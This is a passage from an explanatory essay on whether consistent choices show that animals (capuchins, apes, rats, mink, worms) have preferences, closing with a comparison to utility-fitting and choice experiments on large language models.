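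The fruit options matched the two traders in the capuchins' bonus-or-loss test, and the apes' choices shifted in the same direction. The calculation about delay therefore applies here too, and again makes delay an unlikely explanation. But the effect was modest. In Kanngiesser and Woike's reanalysis, the apes' preference for fruit over peanuts in the gain condition narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057), and they showed no clear preference in the loss condition. Apes that often chose the fruit in one condition also tended to choose it in the other, so individual taste for the gamble mattered as well as the framing.

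Kanngiesser and Woike object that the apes were more willing to take risks for gains than for losses, whereas capuchins and starlings were the opposite. But the results may be compatible. Choosing the peanuts brought no bonus or loss, so in the gain condition an ape that enjoyed bonuses had a reason to choose the fruit besides its attitude to risk. In the 2011 capuchin test, the safe and risky traders added the same amount on average, so a monkey that enjoyed bonuses had no such reason to prefer the risky one.

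Their doubts about calling the effects human-like are harder to answer. People who learn the odds from experience, as animals must, often seek risk rather than avoid it when choosing between gains. When Silberberg and others tested people with the 2011 capuchin procedure, they found no framing effect. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the repeated trading may have bored or embarrassed the people. Even so, the result weakens the argument that humans and capuchins inherited the bias from a common ancestor. Attitudes to risk also vary between experiments on the same species. *Rationality and cognitive bias in captive gorillas’ and orang-utans’ economic decision-making* lists studies in which chimpanzees sought risk and others in which they avoided it.

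### The endowment effect

The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more after coming to own it. In a 1990 experiment, people given an object such as a mug asked about twice as much to sell it as others would pay to buy one. If loss aversion causes the effect, because owners treat giving up the object as a loss, then loss-averse animals should show it too.

In 2007, Sarah Brosnan and colleagues gave chimpanzees a food or a toy and offered to exchange it for another. When given a food, the chimpanzees kept it more often than expected from their choices between the two foods, even when they slightly preferred the other food. They did not do this with toys.

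The chimpanzees may have kept the food because trading took effort or delayed their meal. Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008), in *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, tried to rule out these explanations with the five monkeys from the gamble tests. They first found a fruit and a cereal on which each monkey spent its 12 tokens about equally. Then they gave each monkey 12 pieces of one food instead of tokens and offered the other in exchange. The table shows how many of the 60 pieces the monkeys traded in each condition.

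| Food given | Offered in exchange | Share traded |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Cereal | 1.7% |
| Cereal | Fruit | 15% |
| Fruit | Marshmallow treat | 93.3% |
| Cereal | Marshmallow treat | 81.7% |
| Fruit | Cereal and an oat | 5% |
| Cereal | Fruit and an oat | 21.7% |
| Almond in its shell | Shelled almond | 23.3% |

The marshmallow trades show that the monkeys understood they could exchange food. The oat was meant to make up for the effort of trading, since every monkey would hand over a token for a single oat. The almonds tested impatience, because a shelled almond is quicker to eat. Four monkeys kept nearly all their unshelled almonds, and the fifth traded all of its.

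These controls make effort an unlikely explanation, but the monkeys may still have found it hard to give up food. A monkey cannot eat a token, so what it accepts in exchange for one does not measure how hard it is to part with fruit. The marshmallow trades show that the monkeys could resist eating the food in their hands for a much better treat, but resisting may still have been hard. The almond result could also reflect a preference for one kind of almond, because the researchers did not first check which kind the monkeys preferred, and capuchins are skilled at opening nuts.

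Kanngiesser, Santos and colleagues (2011), in *The Limits of Endowment Effects in Great Apes*, tested chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans with food and with tools. They put the food in transparent tubes so that the apes could not eat it immediately. Of 22 apes, 18 percent chose a slice of banana over a food pellet, but 64 percent kept a slice when they already had one and could trade it for a pellet. Of those given a pellet, 95 percent kept it.

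The apes may have been reluctant to give up good food whatever the offer. When the experimenter offered an identical item, 86 percent kept what they had. All 22 had traded a piece of carrot for the better foods at the start, but by the end only about 60 percent did. They returned the empty tubes 96 percent of the time for no reward, so they were not reluctant to hand things over in general. In another experiment, with nine bonobos and orangutans, owning 12 pieces of food instead of one made no detectable difference. The sample favored willing traders, since the researchers had excluded 12 apes that would not trade the carrot.

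The effect disappeared with tools. Another group, including many of the same apes, got sticks they could use to reach half a grape. Given a choice, 70 percent took a plastic stick over a wooden one, but only 17 percent kept the plastic stick when offered the wooden one for it. Most later traded a working stick for one too short to reach the grape. Under revealed preference, that trade would imply that they preferred a useless tool to a useful one. Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest instead that the apes enjoyed trading with the experimenter or thought they were supposed to hand the stick over.

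They also suggest that the apes kept food because they found it hard to resist eating it. This would explain why the effect appears with food but not with tools or toys. A general tendency to overvalue possessions would not explain that difference, unless apes do not treat tools as possessions. The tubes delayed eating but left the food in the ape's hands, so a stronger test would give an ape a token for a particular food stored out of sight and offer to exchange it for a token for another food. If the ape still favored whichever token it already had, difficulty resisting food would be a much less plausible explanation.

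### Ranking outcomes from a reference point

In the bonus-or-loss test, the two traders gave the same amounts of apple with the same probabilities, so any utility function that depends only on the food received assigns them equal value. A monkey that valued them equally could still divide its trades in any ratio, including 71 to 29. But the traders swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey had to switch sides to stay with the same trader, which it would have had no reason to do if only the food mattered.

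This preference may be weak, because the monkeys never had to give up food for it. In the better-gamble test, they accepted frequent losses for an average of half a piece more. In the logistic model, seeing a piece removed affected their choices only about as much as getting a quarter of a piece less. The experimenters could have measured the strength of the preference directly by gradually reducing what the bonus trader gave until the monkeys switched.

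The endowment trades contain a clearer contradiction. Monkeys that had fruit usually kept it rather than trade it for cereal and an oat, and monkeys that had cereal usually kept it rather than trade it for fruit and an oat. If an extra oat is worth having, the first choice implies a preference for fruit over cereal and the second implies the reverse, so no single ranking of the foods fits both.

The monkeys' choices are consistent if we treat fruit they already have and fruit they could get as different goods. This redescription can be tested, like those based on hunger, because experimenters control what an animal holds or sees first. The monkeys depart from a ranking of final outcomes in a predictable direction, so the departures are not just noise, and a model that includes the reference point describes their choices better than one without it.

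But such a model has to specify the reference point in advance, because a researcher who can choose after seeing the results between what the animal was shown, what it expected and what it already had can fit many patterns of choice. For the starlings, the reference point was the amount they had learned to expect. The capuchins in the certain-loss test had traded for many sessions with someone who always gave one piece, so they should have expected one piece. They lost nothing relative to that expectation, yet they still avoided this trader. If loss aversion explains their choices at all, their reference point must have been the two pieces shown in the dish.

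Other findings limit how far the model extends. In *Too Good to Be True*, two rhesus monkeys took more than twice as long to accept a food pellet after seeing a marshmallow, as expected if they felt a loss. But monkeys in the study also reacted negatively to offers better than expected, which suggests that surprise may matter as well as loss. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* found that capuchins learned which of two goods was more expensive without coming to prefer it, although people often value a product more when its price is higher. Capuchins' choices therefore depend on some features of a trade besides the food, but not on all those that influence people.

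## What consistent choice does and does not show about preference

A utility function with a reference point can describe the capuchins' trades, and simpler functions fit the choices of many other animals. Arguing from such a fit that an animal has preferences takes three steps. First, the animal's choices satisfy GARP. Second, Afriat's theorem implies that some utility function therefore fits them. Third, the animal ranks its options, and that ranking causes its choices.

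No theorem supports the step from the function to the ranking. Katzen and colleagues write that worms behave "as if" they maintain a representation of subjective value, which leaves open whether worms represent value at all. Whether the third step follows depends on what a preference is, which economists and philosophers disagree about.

### Preference as a pattern in choice

On the as-if view, the third step adds nothing to the second, because saying that a rat prefers one basket to another is only shorthand for describing its choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts this view with classical models, which start from a preference, such as a liking for whatever gives more pleasure, and derive choice from it.

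Kagel and Battalio use the as-if view to defend experiments on animals against a possible objection, that economic theory is about choosers who calculate what is best, which only humans can do. They answer that it is unclear whether observation could show that such calculations underlie human choices, or that animals lack a more primitive version of the ability. They also quote an earlier version of Samuelson's falling-apple comparison, which uses a particle instead of an apple. They think experimenters can instead find out when the theory's predictions hold.

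This approach applies the same standard to a person, a rat and an ant colony, and doesn't require guessing what happens inside them. It also allows strict tests, since a function that fits some choices may fail to predict others. For instance, the monkeys' indifference curves predicted choices that the experimenters had not used to draw them.

An as-if preference cannot explain the choices it summarizes. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, objects that if preferring something just means choosing it, then "he preferred it" answers every question about why someone chose something. He adds that people have preferences about outcomes they cannot choose, such as who wins an election, since a voter chooses only how to vote. The as-if view also implies that a rat that always presses the left lever prefers whatever drink is there.

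### Preference as an evaluation that explains choice

Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of the chooser that helps cause the choice. An early version of their argument, from Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), is that the axioms of revealed preference seem reasonable only because people already assume that choices reveal underlying preferences.

Hausman defines preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank options, whereas a person can want several things without ranking them. They are subjective because they concern the options as the chooser understands them, and total because they include everything that influences the choice apart from beliefs and constraints. The evaluation doesn't have to be careful or well informed, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

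The mentalists' best argument is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The philosopher Guala, in *Preferences*, gives the example of Tony and Vincent, who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences. Similarly, the pigeons that took a small, early reward may have wanted food soon or just overlooked the pause after each reward.

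The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the behavioral view by describing the options as the chooser believes them to be. Under this description, Tony chose from a list that did not include Pizza Vesuvio, so his choice doesn't reveal how he ranks it. Hausman replies that observers then can't tell from Tony's behavior what he was choosing between. They first have to know what he believes, and working that out from his actions requires assumptions about his preferences.

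Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs exist because the best theories of choice refer to them. Economists should withhold this acceptance only if they have reason to doubt the theories. This follows ordinary scientific practice, since physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories refer to them, although nobody observes an electron directly. Dietrich and List think the argument holds even if choices are the only evidence for preferences and beliefs, just as archaeologists develop theories about how people lived from only pots and other objects.

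This argument supports the existence of preferences only where the theory that refers to them does better than its rivals. In experiments where melioration predicts pigeons' choices better, the argument gives no reason to think that the pigeons rank total amounts of food. The theory's success with people does not establish that other species have preferences, because the best explanation of an animal's choices may be different.

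### Preference as a disposition

Guala rejects both views and treats a preference as a disposition, like the solubility of salt, which dissolves in water whether or not anyone knows the chemistry. On this view, a creature with a preference behaves in a certain way in certain circumstances, given its beliefs, and the mechanism can vary. In one of Guala's examples, Tony gets sick after eating pepperoni pizza and later refuses it three times, first because of a gut feeling, then because he remembers being ill, and finally out of habit. Guala counts this as a single preference.

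This view can be applied to animals without showing that their minds work like human ones. Guala's evidence is that an animal's behavior changes systematically when experimenters vary the benefits and drawbacks of its options, which lets them find the point at which it is indifferent. Mice that work for different kinds of water produce regular demand curves. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. An ant colony could have a preference in the same sense, even though that preference would depend on recruitment and a quorum rather than on any one ant's brain. Hausman accepts Guala's point and now limits his own account to human preferences.

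The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar position. He observed that someone playing against a chess computer can best predict its moves by ignoring its circuits and assuming that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board. He called this the intentional stance, and held that a system really does have beliefs and desires if the stance predicts its behavior reliably and in detail. By this standard, a few choices between two drinks are weak evidence of desire, since a much simpler description may predict them just as well. A pattern of choices that persists through many changes of circumstance is stronger evidence.

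One objection to treating preferences as dispositions is that dispositions explain very little. Guala recalls Molière's joke about the claim that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Guala answers that economists use preferences to explain behavior, while explaining why a creature has those preferences is a separate task for psychologists or biologists.

The mentalist and dispositional views may also be closer than they seem. Dietrich and List identify mental states largely by their role in producing behavior. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that hypotheses about mental states understood this way amount to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, much of the disagreement about animals is over how wide a range of circumstances the pattern of behavior has to cover.

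### Why consistency is neither sufficient nor necessary

An animal can choose consistently without having a preference, unless a preference is only a pattern in choice. Fixed rules and melioration (shifting toward whichever option has the higher recent rate of reward) can both produce choices that fit a utility function, even if the animal does not rank the options.

Consistency isn't necessary for having preferences either. Some people in the experiments described earlier violated GARP, but it would be strange to conclude that they had no preferences. Hausman argues that the axioms describe an idealized chooser and don't define preference. Someone who cannot rank every pair of options may still prefer some to others.

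Guala's example of a car buyer shows how preferences can even produce a cycle. The table ranks three cars on three attributes.

| Attribute | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

Weighing comfort, speed and price together takes effort, so the buyer picks whichever car is better on two of the three. The buyer therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. No ranking of the cars fits these choices, but the buyer's preferences for comfort, speed and a low price explain all of them. Gray jays may similarly want both food and safety without having a single ranking of the tubes.

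An animal's choices must still show some regularity. If they had nothing to do with what the options contained, they would give no reason to attribute preferences to the animal.

In 2006 Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings of rationality: reasoning, consistent choice and behavior that maximizes fitness. Katzen and colleagues draw a similar distinction for worms. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* discusses an example from Kacelnik and two colleagues, in which animals sometimes try a poorer option to check whether conditions have changed. This checking is biologically useful, though the animals get less food in the short run and their choices can appear intransitive.

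A preference in the mentalists' sense does not require reasoning, consistency or a benefit to survival. An animal might evaluate two foods without reasoning about them, rank them inconsistently and want the one that is worse for its survival.

### Changing what a reward is worth

In 1980 Kagel and Battalio wrote that telling calculated optimization from as-if optimization would require predictions that hold for one and not the other. They knew of no attempts to find any. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a relevant experiment the following year, although they were studying how rats learn rather than testing consumer theory.

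Outcome devaluation experiments make a reward unattractive and then test, without giving rewards, whether the animal still works for it. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and got another kind for free. The experimenters then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods, so that it came to avoid that food. When the rats next had access to the lever, pressing it produced nothing. Rats averse to the food they had earned pressed less than rats averse to the free food.

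The test works only because the lever delivered no food during it. If it had, the rats could have stopped pressing because each press now brought something unpleasant. Without food, they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. Illness alone does not explain the difference between the groups, because both had been ill. If the rats had pressed purely out of habit, because pressing had brought food in the past, their new aversion would have made no difference.

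This is close to what mentalists mean by preference, since the rats' evaluation of the food and something like a belief about how to get it together affected their behavior. The result shows that what the rats did depended on the current value of a particular outcome, but not that they calculated anything.

Overtraining can remove this dependence on the reward's current value. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 500 rewards kept pressing for devalued food, while rats that had earned only 100 pressed less. In the demand experiments, many animals worked for weeks or months. A rat could begin pressing for root beer because it wants it and end up pressing out of habit while still choosing the same basket, so we could not tell the difference from the consistency of its choices.

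The schedule of reward also affects whether pressing becomes a habit. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues found that rats trained on a ratio schedule pressed less after devaluation, whereas rats trained on an interval schedule did not. The demand experiments mostly used ratio schedules, and the classic matching experiments used interval schedules. Habit is therefore a more plausible explanation for pigeons that match than for rats that shift their presses between drinks, though only devaluing the rewards in those experiments could confirm this.

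### What an animal will pay for, and its welfare

Researchers who study animal welfare have used demand experiments to find out what captive animals want. In 2001 Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough published a study of farmed mink that could leave their cages to visit several compartments. One contained a pool of water, others contained things such as toys, a tunnel or a second nest, and one was empty. To enter a compartment, a mink had to push open a door, which the experimenters made heavier over time. The mink valued the pool most, judging by how heavy a door they would push to reach it.

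The experimenters then blocked access to some of the resources for a day at a time and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the mink's urine. Cortisol rose about as much when the mink could not reach the pool as when they had no food, but it did not rise when they could not reach the empty compartment.

The hormone measurements are valuable because they are a different kind of evidence from choice and could have contradicted it. But cortisol also rises with exertion and excitement, so it is not a direct measure of suffering. The mink had also already used the pool, and losing a pool may be stressful even if never having had one is not.

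Choice experiments can measure how much an animal values one thing in terms of another. *Viewing animals as economic agents*, for example, measures how averse a rat is to effort by how much extra food it takes to get the rat to press a lever. These exchange rates apply only within a single animal. If one mink pushes a heavier door than another to reach a pool, it may want the pool more, or it may just be stronger. A utility function also cannot show which of two animals cares more, because its numbers have no fixed scale.

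In *What do animals want*, Franks (2019) considers it necessary to ask animals what they want, because human intuition is a poor guide to species that rely mainly on smell or hearing. But Franks adds that researchers increasingly recognize that asking is not enough to ensure welfare. An animal can work for something that harms it, as did the rats that divided their presses between cocaine and safety from shock. Hausman makes a similar point about people, arguing that preferring one thing to another neither implies nor follows from believing that it is better for oneself.

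An animal's choices also do not show whether it feels anything. The online essay *Which animals realize which types of subjective welfare* separates conscious pleasure and displeasure, felt desires, preferences that resemble beliefs about what is better, and preferences based on choice. The worms' choices between bacteria are evidence of only the last kind. A devaluation experiment cannot settle the question either, because it shows how a rat can use what it has learned, not whether the rat feels anything when it does. Dietrich and List limit their argument to the role that mental states play in behavior and set aside what it is like to have them.

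### Evidence that supports attributing a preference

Five kinds of evidence make it more reasonable to say that an animal has a preference, and each counts against a different rival explanation. One is that the animal gives something up to get what it chooses. If neither option requires a sacrifice, a slight bias can determine the choice, but a hermit crab that endures shocks to keep a good shell is giving up something else that matters to it. The animal should also stop if the sacrifice becomes large enough. Guala excludes a drug habit from choice theory if it does not respond to cost at all. Animals without large brains can meet this criterion, since worms sometimes cross a potentially lethal chemical barrier to reach food.

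The preference should also carry over to other tasks, because a rule that an animal has learned for one apparatus may be useless in another. Katzen and colleagues describe worms that had lived with high-quality food and later avoided medium-quality food on a new plate, although they had encountered neither food on that plate before. By contrast, two macaques' utility curves from gambles did not match their curves from choices between guaranteed amounts. A failure to transfer does not rule out a preference altogether. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal's reasons for acting can be tied to a specific context. In such cases, researchers should attribute a preference limited to that context.

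Third, the animal's behavior should change when the outcome changes in value, even before the animal has experienced the new result of its action. Rats have passed this test after moderate training. The evidence from worms is weaker. Pairing the less preferred of two foods with cocaine or methamphetamine can reverse a worm's preference, but the worm may only have learned to approach whatever it encountered with the drug, which doesn't require knowing that a particular action leads to a particular food.

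Fourth, the preference should survive changes that make no difference to the outcome, such as moving a drink to the other lever or adding a decoy. *Temnothorax* colonies pass the decoy test better than isolated ants do. To decide which changes are irrelevant, researchers have to judge what the animal cares about, and they should do so before they see its choices. The capuchins, for example, cared whether a piece of apple came as a bonus, but an observer who counted only the food would have called that irrelevant.

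Finally, the preference should predict new choices better than a simpler rule does. The monkeys' indifference curves do this when compared with a rule of picking the taller bars. The comparison also has to include rules that respond to price, such as the worms' steering reflex. To show that a worm ranks combinations of foods, researchers would have to find a situation where the ranking and the reflex lead to different choices.

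## Choice experiments on language models compared with those on animals

Researchers have also run choice experiments on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Developers train these models to predict human writing and then adjust them to follow instructions. A utility function fits many of their choices. As with the worms, a good fit does not show whether the model ranks the options or a simpler process produces its answers.

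### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a procedure that later researchers have adopted or tested. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and presented them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which of the two states of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They also asked the questions with the options in the opposite order, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

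Models do not always repeat their answers, so the researchers estimated how often a model picks one outcome over another. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

*P* = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the first outcome 84 percent of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the answers, and the averages give the model's utility ranking.

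The formula comes from Louis Thurstone. Economists dismissed his experiment with hats, shoes and overcoats as irrelevant to actual choice. The same objection applies to the data of Mazeika and colleagues, which they class as mainly stated preferences because they asked the models what they preferred.

The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. But the outcomes varied so much that many comparisons were easy, as in the monkeys' test of Arrow's axiom. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, much as neurons in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex tracked the indifference curves. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues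 conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

Some of the rankings conflict with what the models say when asked directly. The researchers fitted curves to the utilities of saving different numbers of people and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked. Either the ranking reflects a value that the model does not report, or it results from a format that forces the model to choose between lives.

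### Tests with budgets, menus and cycles

Testing GARP requires choices from budgets, so choices between pairs of outcomes do not test it. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which Yiting Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, food and other people's welfare. The model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. But the experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and a model that always spent half its budget on each good would have scored a perfect 1.

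Andrews proposes penalizing models during training when their choices violate GARP. If developers do this, consistency will be weaker evidence that a model has preferences of its own, because the training rewards consistent choices regardless of what produces them. Andrews also stresses that a perfectly consistent model could pursue terrible goals.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks. For seven models, they read the internal scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token. With these scores, an experimenter can get a choice probability directly instead of repeating the question hundreds of times. The calculation has the same form as a standard economic model of random choice, with the scores as utilities.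 But the form is the same when a language model does arithmetic, so it is not evidence of a preference.

All twelve models favored a portfolio that offered a higher return at lower risk, and all were risk-averse. When two of a model's choices implied a ranking of three portfolios, its remaining choice agreed with that ranking 86 percent of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku and at least 95 percent for the others. The models did much worse when both options were the same portfolio and neither label should have been favored. Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, for example, gave one of the two labels an average probability of more than 99.9 percent.

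Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Based on the index they report, this changed the odds between the original two by about 17 percent in the most stable model and by a factor of about 15 in the least stable. These changes violate independence, although the order of the original two usually stayed the same. The decoys that swayed bees and hummingbirds were different, because they were clearly worse than only one of the original options.

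*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) is the most direct challenge to fitting a single ranking. Seven models compared every pair of items within four sets of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, reversed the order of the options and labeled them with random letters.

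The researchers then tested strong stochastic transitivity, which the gray jays' choices had violated. The models' violations were larger than a single ranking with random noise would produce, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. The model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

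The test assumes that noise is the same for every item, but it can vary in Thurstone's formula. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with variances of 0.02 for A and B but 4 for C. The model then picks A over B 99 percent of the time but A over C only 69 percent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the model has a single ranking. But unequal noise cannot explain a true cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average utility still wins more than half the time.

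Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions, like the imaginary bee that switched between three rankings of flowers. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking. But for Google's Gemma 4 31B, the mixture contained only one ranking of the people in the car dilemmas, and the model's choices still violated transitivity. Comparing people on several attributes could produce such violations without multiple rankings, as in the example of the car buyer.

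A more basic problem is that a good fit cannot show whether a ranking describes preferences or beliefs, because the same procedure fits rankings to both. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to factual questions about city size placed Denver third on the list, and the most common ranking placed it 41st. These rankings describe confused beliefs about the city's size, not a preference for Denver to be large.

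### Judgments about a person's preferences

A model can also estimate what someone else wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models descriptions of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that a traveler would pay $300 for one flight and $380 for another, and that the flights cost $250 and $290. The second flight is the better deal by $40, so the model should answer that the second flight's price could rise by $40 before the traveler became indifferent between the two. The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed substantially, even when averaged over many repetitions. This inconsistency is a problem for software that shops on someone's behalf, but it does not show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent.

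Studies of a language model's own preferences are not always clearly separate from studies that use a model to learn about people. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves, and used the model's choices to predict people's choices.

### Ranking an outcome and working for it

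A rat in a demand experiment has to work for the drink it chooses, but a language model chooses by producing one letter, which takes the same effort for every outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) therefore tested whether seven models would do better work for outcomes they ranked highly.

The researchers first fitted a utility ranking for each model in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fit. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. The outcome came from either the top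 or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of three other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, compared work done for a top-third outcome with work done for a bottom-third one.

Work that models did for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of non-tied comparisons (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The table compares this result with other changes to the prompt.

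| Work written with | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| An instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| A statement that the model is "world-class" | A statement that it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |
| A highly ranked outcome | The ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% |

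The effort instruction improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman found that larger differences in utility between the two outcomes did not tend to produce better work, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not help. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve the work compared with a prompt that promised nothing.

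The models may have treated the promises as fiction. The result for harmful outcomes shows that they did not ignore the promises entirely, but the researchers chose causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the models may have been partly refusing the task, even though the researchers had removed outright refusals. A disposition to do worse work for a harmful cause could count as a preference on Guala's view, but the fitted rankings did not predict how well the models worked.

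Animals do not always work harder for better rewards either. Reinagel's rats did fewer trials when the drops of water were larger, but they could stop when they had drunk enough. Having enough cannot explain the models' results, because each piece of writing could win only one outcome. A closer comparison is with mink, which pushed much heavier doors to reach a pool than to reach other compartments. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual procedure does not find desires that motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate animals. They did not test the most capable models available because of the expense.

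### Where rankings do predict behavior

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences predicted some kinds of behavior. They measured how five models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, and then asked the models in separate conversations to advise a user on where to donate. The advice closely followed the rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice involving recipients they ranked low.

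Asking a model which of two recipients deserves a donation is almost the same as asking which one it prefers, so the correlation between the two sets of answers is modest evidence of a general preference. The refusals are stronger evidence, because nobody had asked the models to express a ranking by refusing.

The link was much weaker when the models had to perform a task. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they ranked highly, but the difference between the most and least preferred was less than one percentage point. One model tended to do the opposite, and two showed no clear effect. They found no effect on more complex tasks that required tools, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one. They suggest that training to be helpful may override the models'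 preferences, or that the rankings may reflect learned associations that have little influence on behavior.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another partial failure. It fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the last round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. Predicted and actual results differed most consistently for the model's own payoff.

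Developers have also tested which tasks models choose. Anthropic did this with its Claude 4 models as part of an assessment of their possible welfare. It described the test in the models' system card, a document that covers the models and the company's evaluations of them. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* describes a similar experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The options included writing a guide to building a cheap water filter, doing nothing, and doing anything the model liked.

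Both tests gave the opt-out option a rating of zero, so a positive rating means the model tends to choose a task over opting out. The opt-out option plays the same role as the empty compartment in the mink experiment. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* used the Bradley–Terry model, in which a task rated 1 beats an option rated 0 about 73 percent of the time. A shared zero makes it easier to compare language models, but a higher rating does not show that one model cares more than another, because it may only mean that the model answers more predictably.

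### How the experiments differ

Most of the outcomes in experiments on language models are only described. A rat drinks the root beer it chooses, but no one receives a kayak when a model chooses that option. Many experiments on people have the same weakness. With models, experimenters can make some outcomes real by having the model do the task it chose or by donating the money. Zhou and Ackerman's result would be more convincing if the models had good reason to believe the promises.

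Models also have no bodily needs, and their budgets are usually imaginary. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers willingness to pay from models' choices, but a model that chooses an expensive room gives up nothing. Experimenters could create real scarcity by limiting how many web searches a model can make. Running out would keep the model from finishing a task, but would not harm it the way a lack of water harms a rat. Because models don't get hungry, experiments on them also avoid a confound in animal studies, where an extra option can change an animal's choices by leaving it better fed.

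An animal learns from experience what each lever delivers, while a model usually reads the terms in its prompt. The rats that violated the independence axiom may have done so because they had not learned the odds, but this explanation is less likely for a model that has just read them. However, a model may be choosing only because it was instructed to answer. A rat can stop pressing, whereas Slama and colleagues used prompts or prewritten response openings to get the models to comply. If a model would otherwise decline to choose, its ranking of the options may exist only because the format requires one. Letting the model opt out reduces this problem.

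Researchers commonly put each question in a new conversation, so the model has no memory of its earlier answers. This rules out habits formed during the experiment, like the one Kagel and Battalio suspected in their root beer drinker. It also makes questions about the future hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to 60 months later, and GPT-4o's choices closely fitted the hyperbolic formula. Unlike the pigeons, which waited for their grain, the model did not wait for anything, so its answers may reflect how people discount money rather than any impatience of its own. An experimenter could instead make a model complete a long series of steps before doing the task it chose.

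The evidence on how much wording affects models' choices is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings changed little across seven languages, with spelling mistakes, or after long passages of computer code. But in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models divided money equally in simple games, but that hiding the social context shifted their choices.

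A model can respond to these cues and still be consistent, because a premium product bought as a treat may be a different option from the same product bought for everyday use. People respond to such cues too. A choice that changes only with the order of the options is harder to defend. Animals can have similar biases, which is why the experimenters in the capuchin study swapped sides after every trade. Swapping removes the bias from the average, but a user who asks a model only once may still get an answer that depends on the order.

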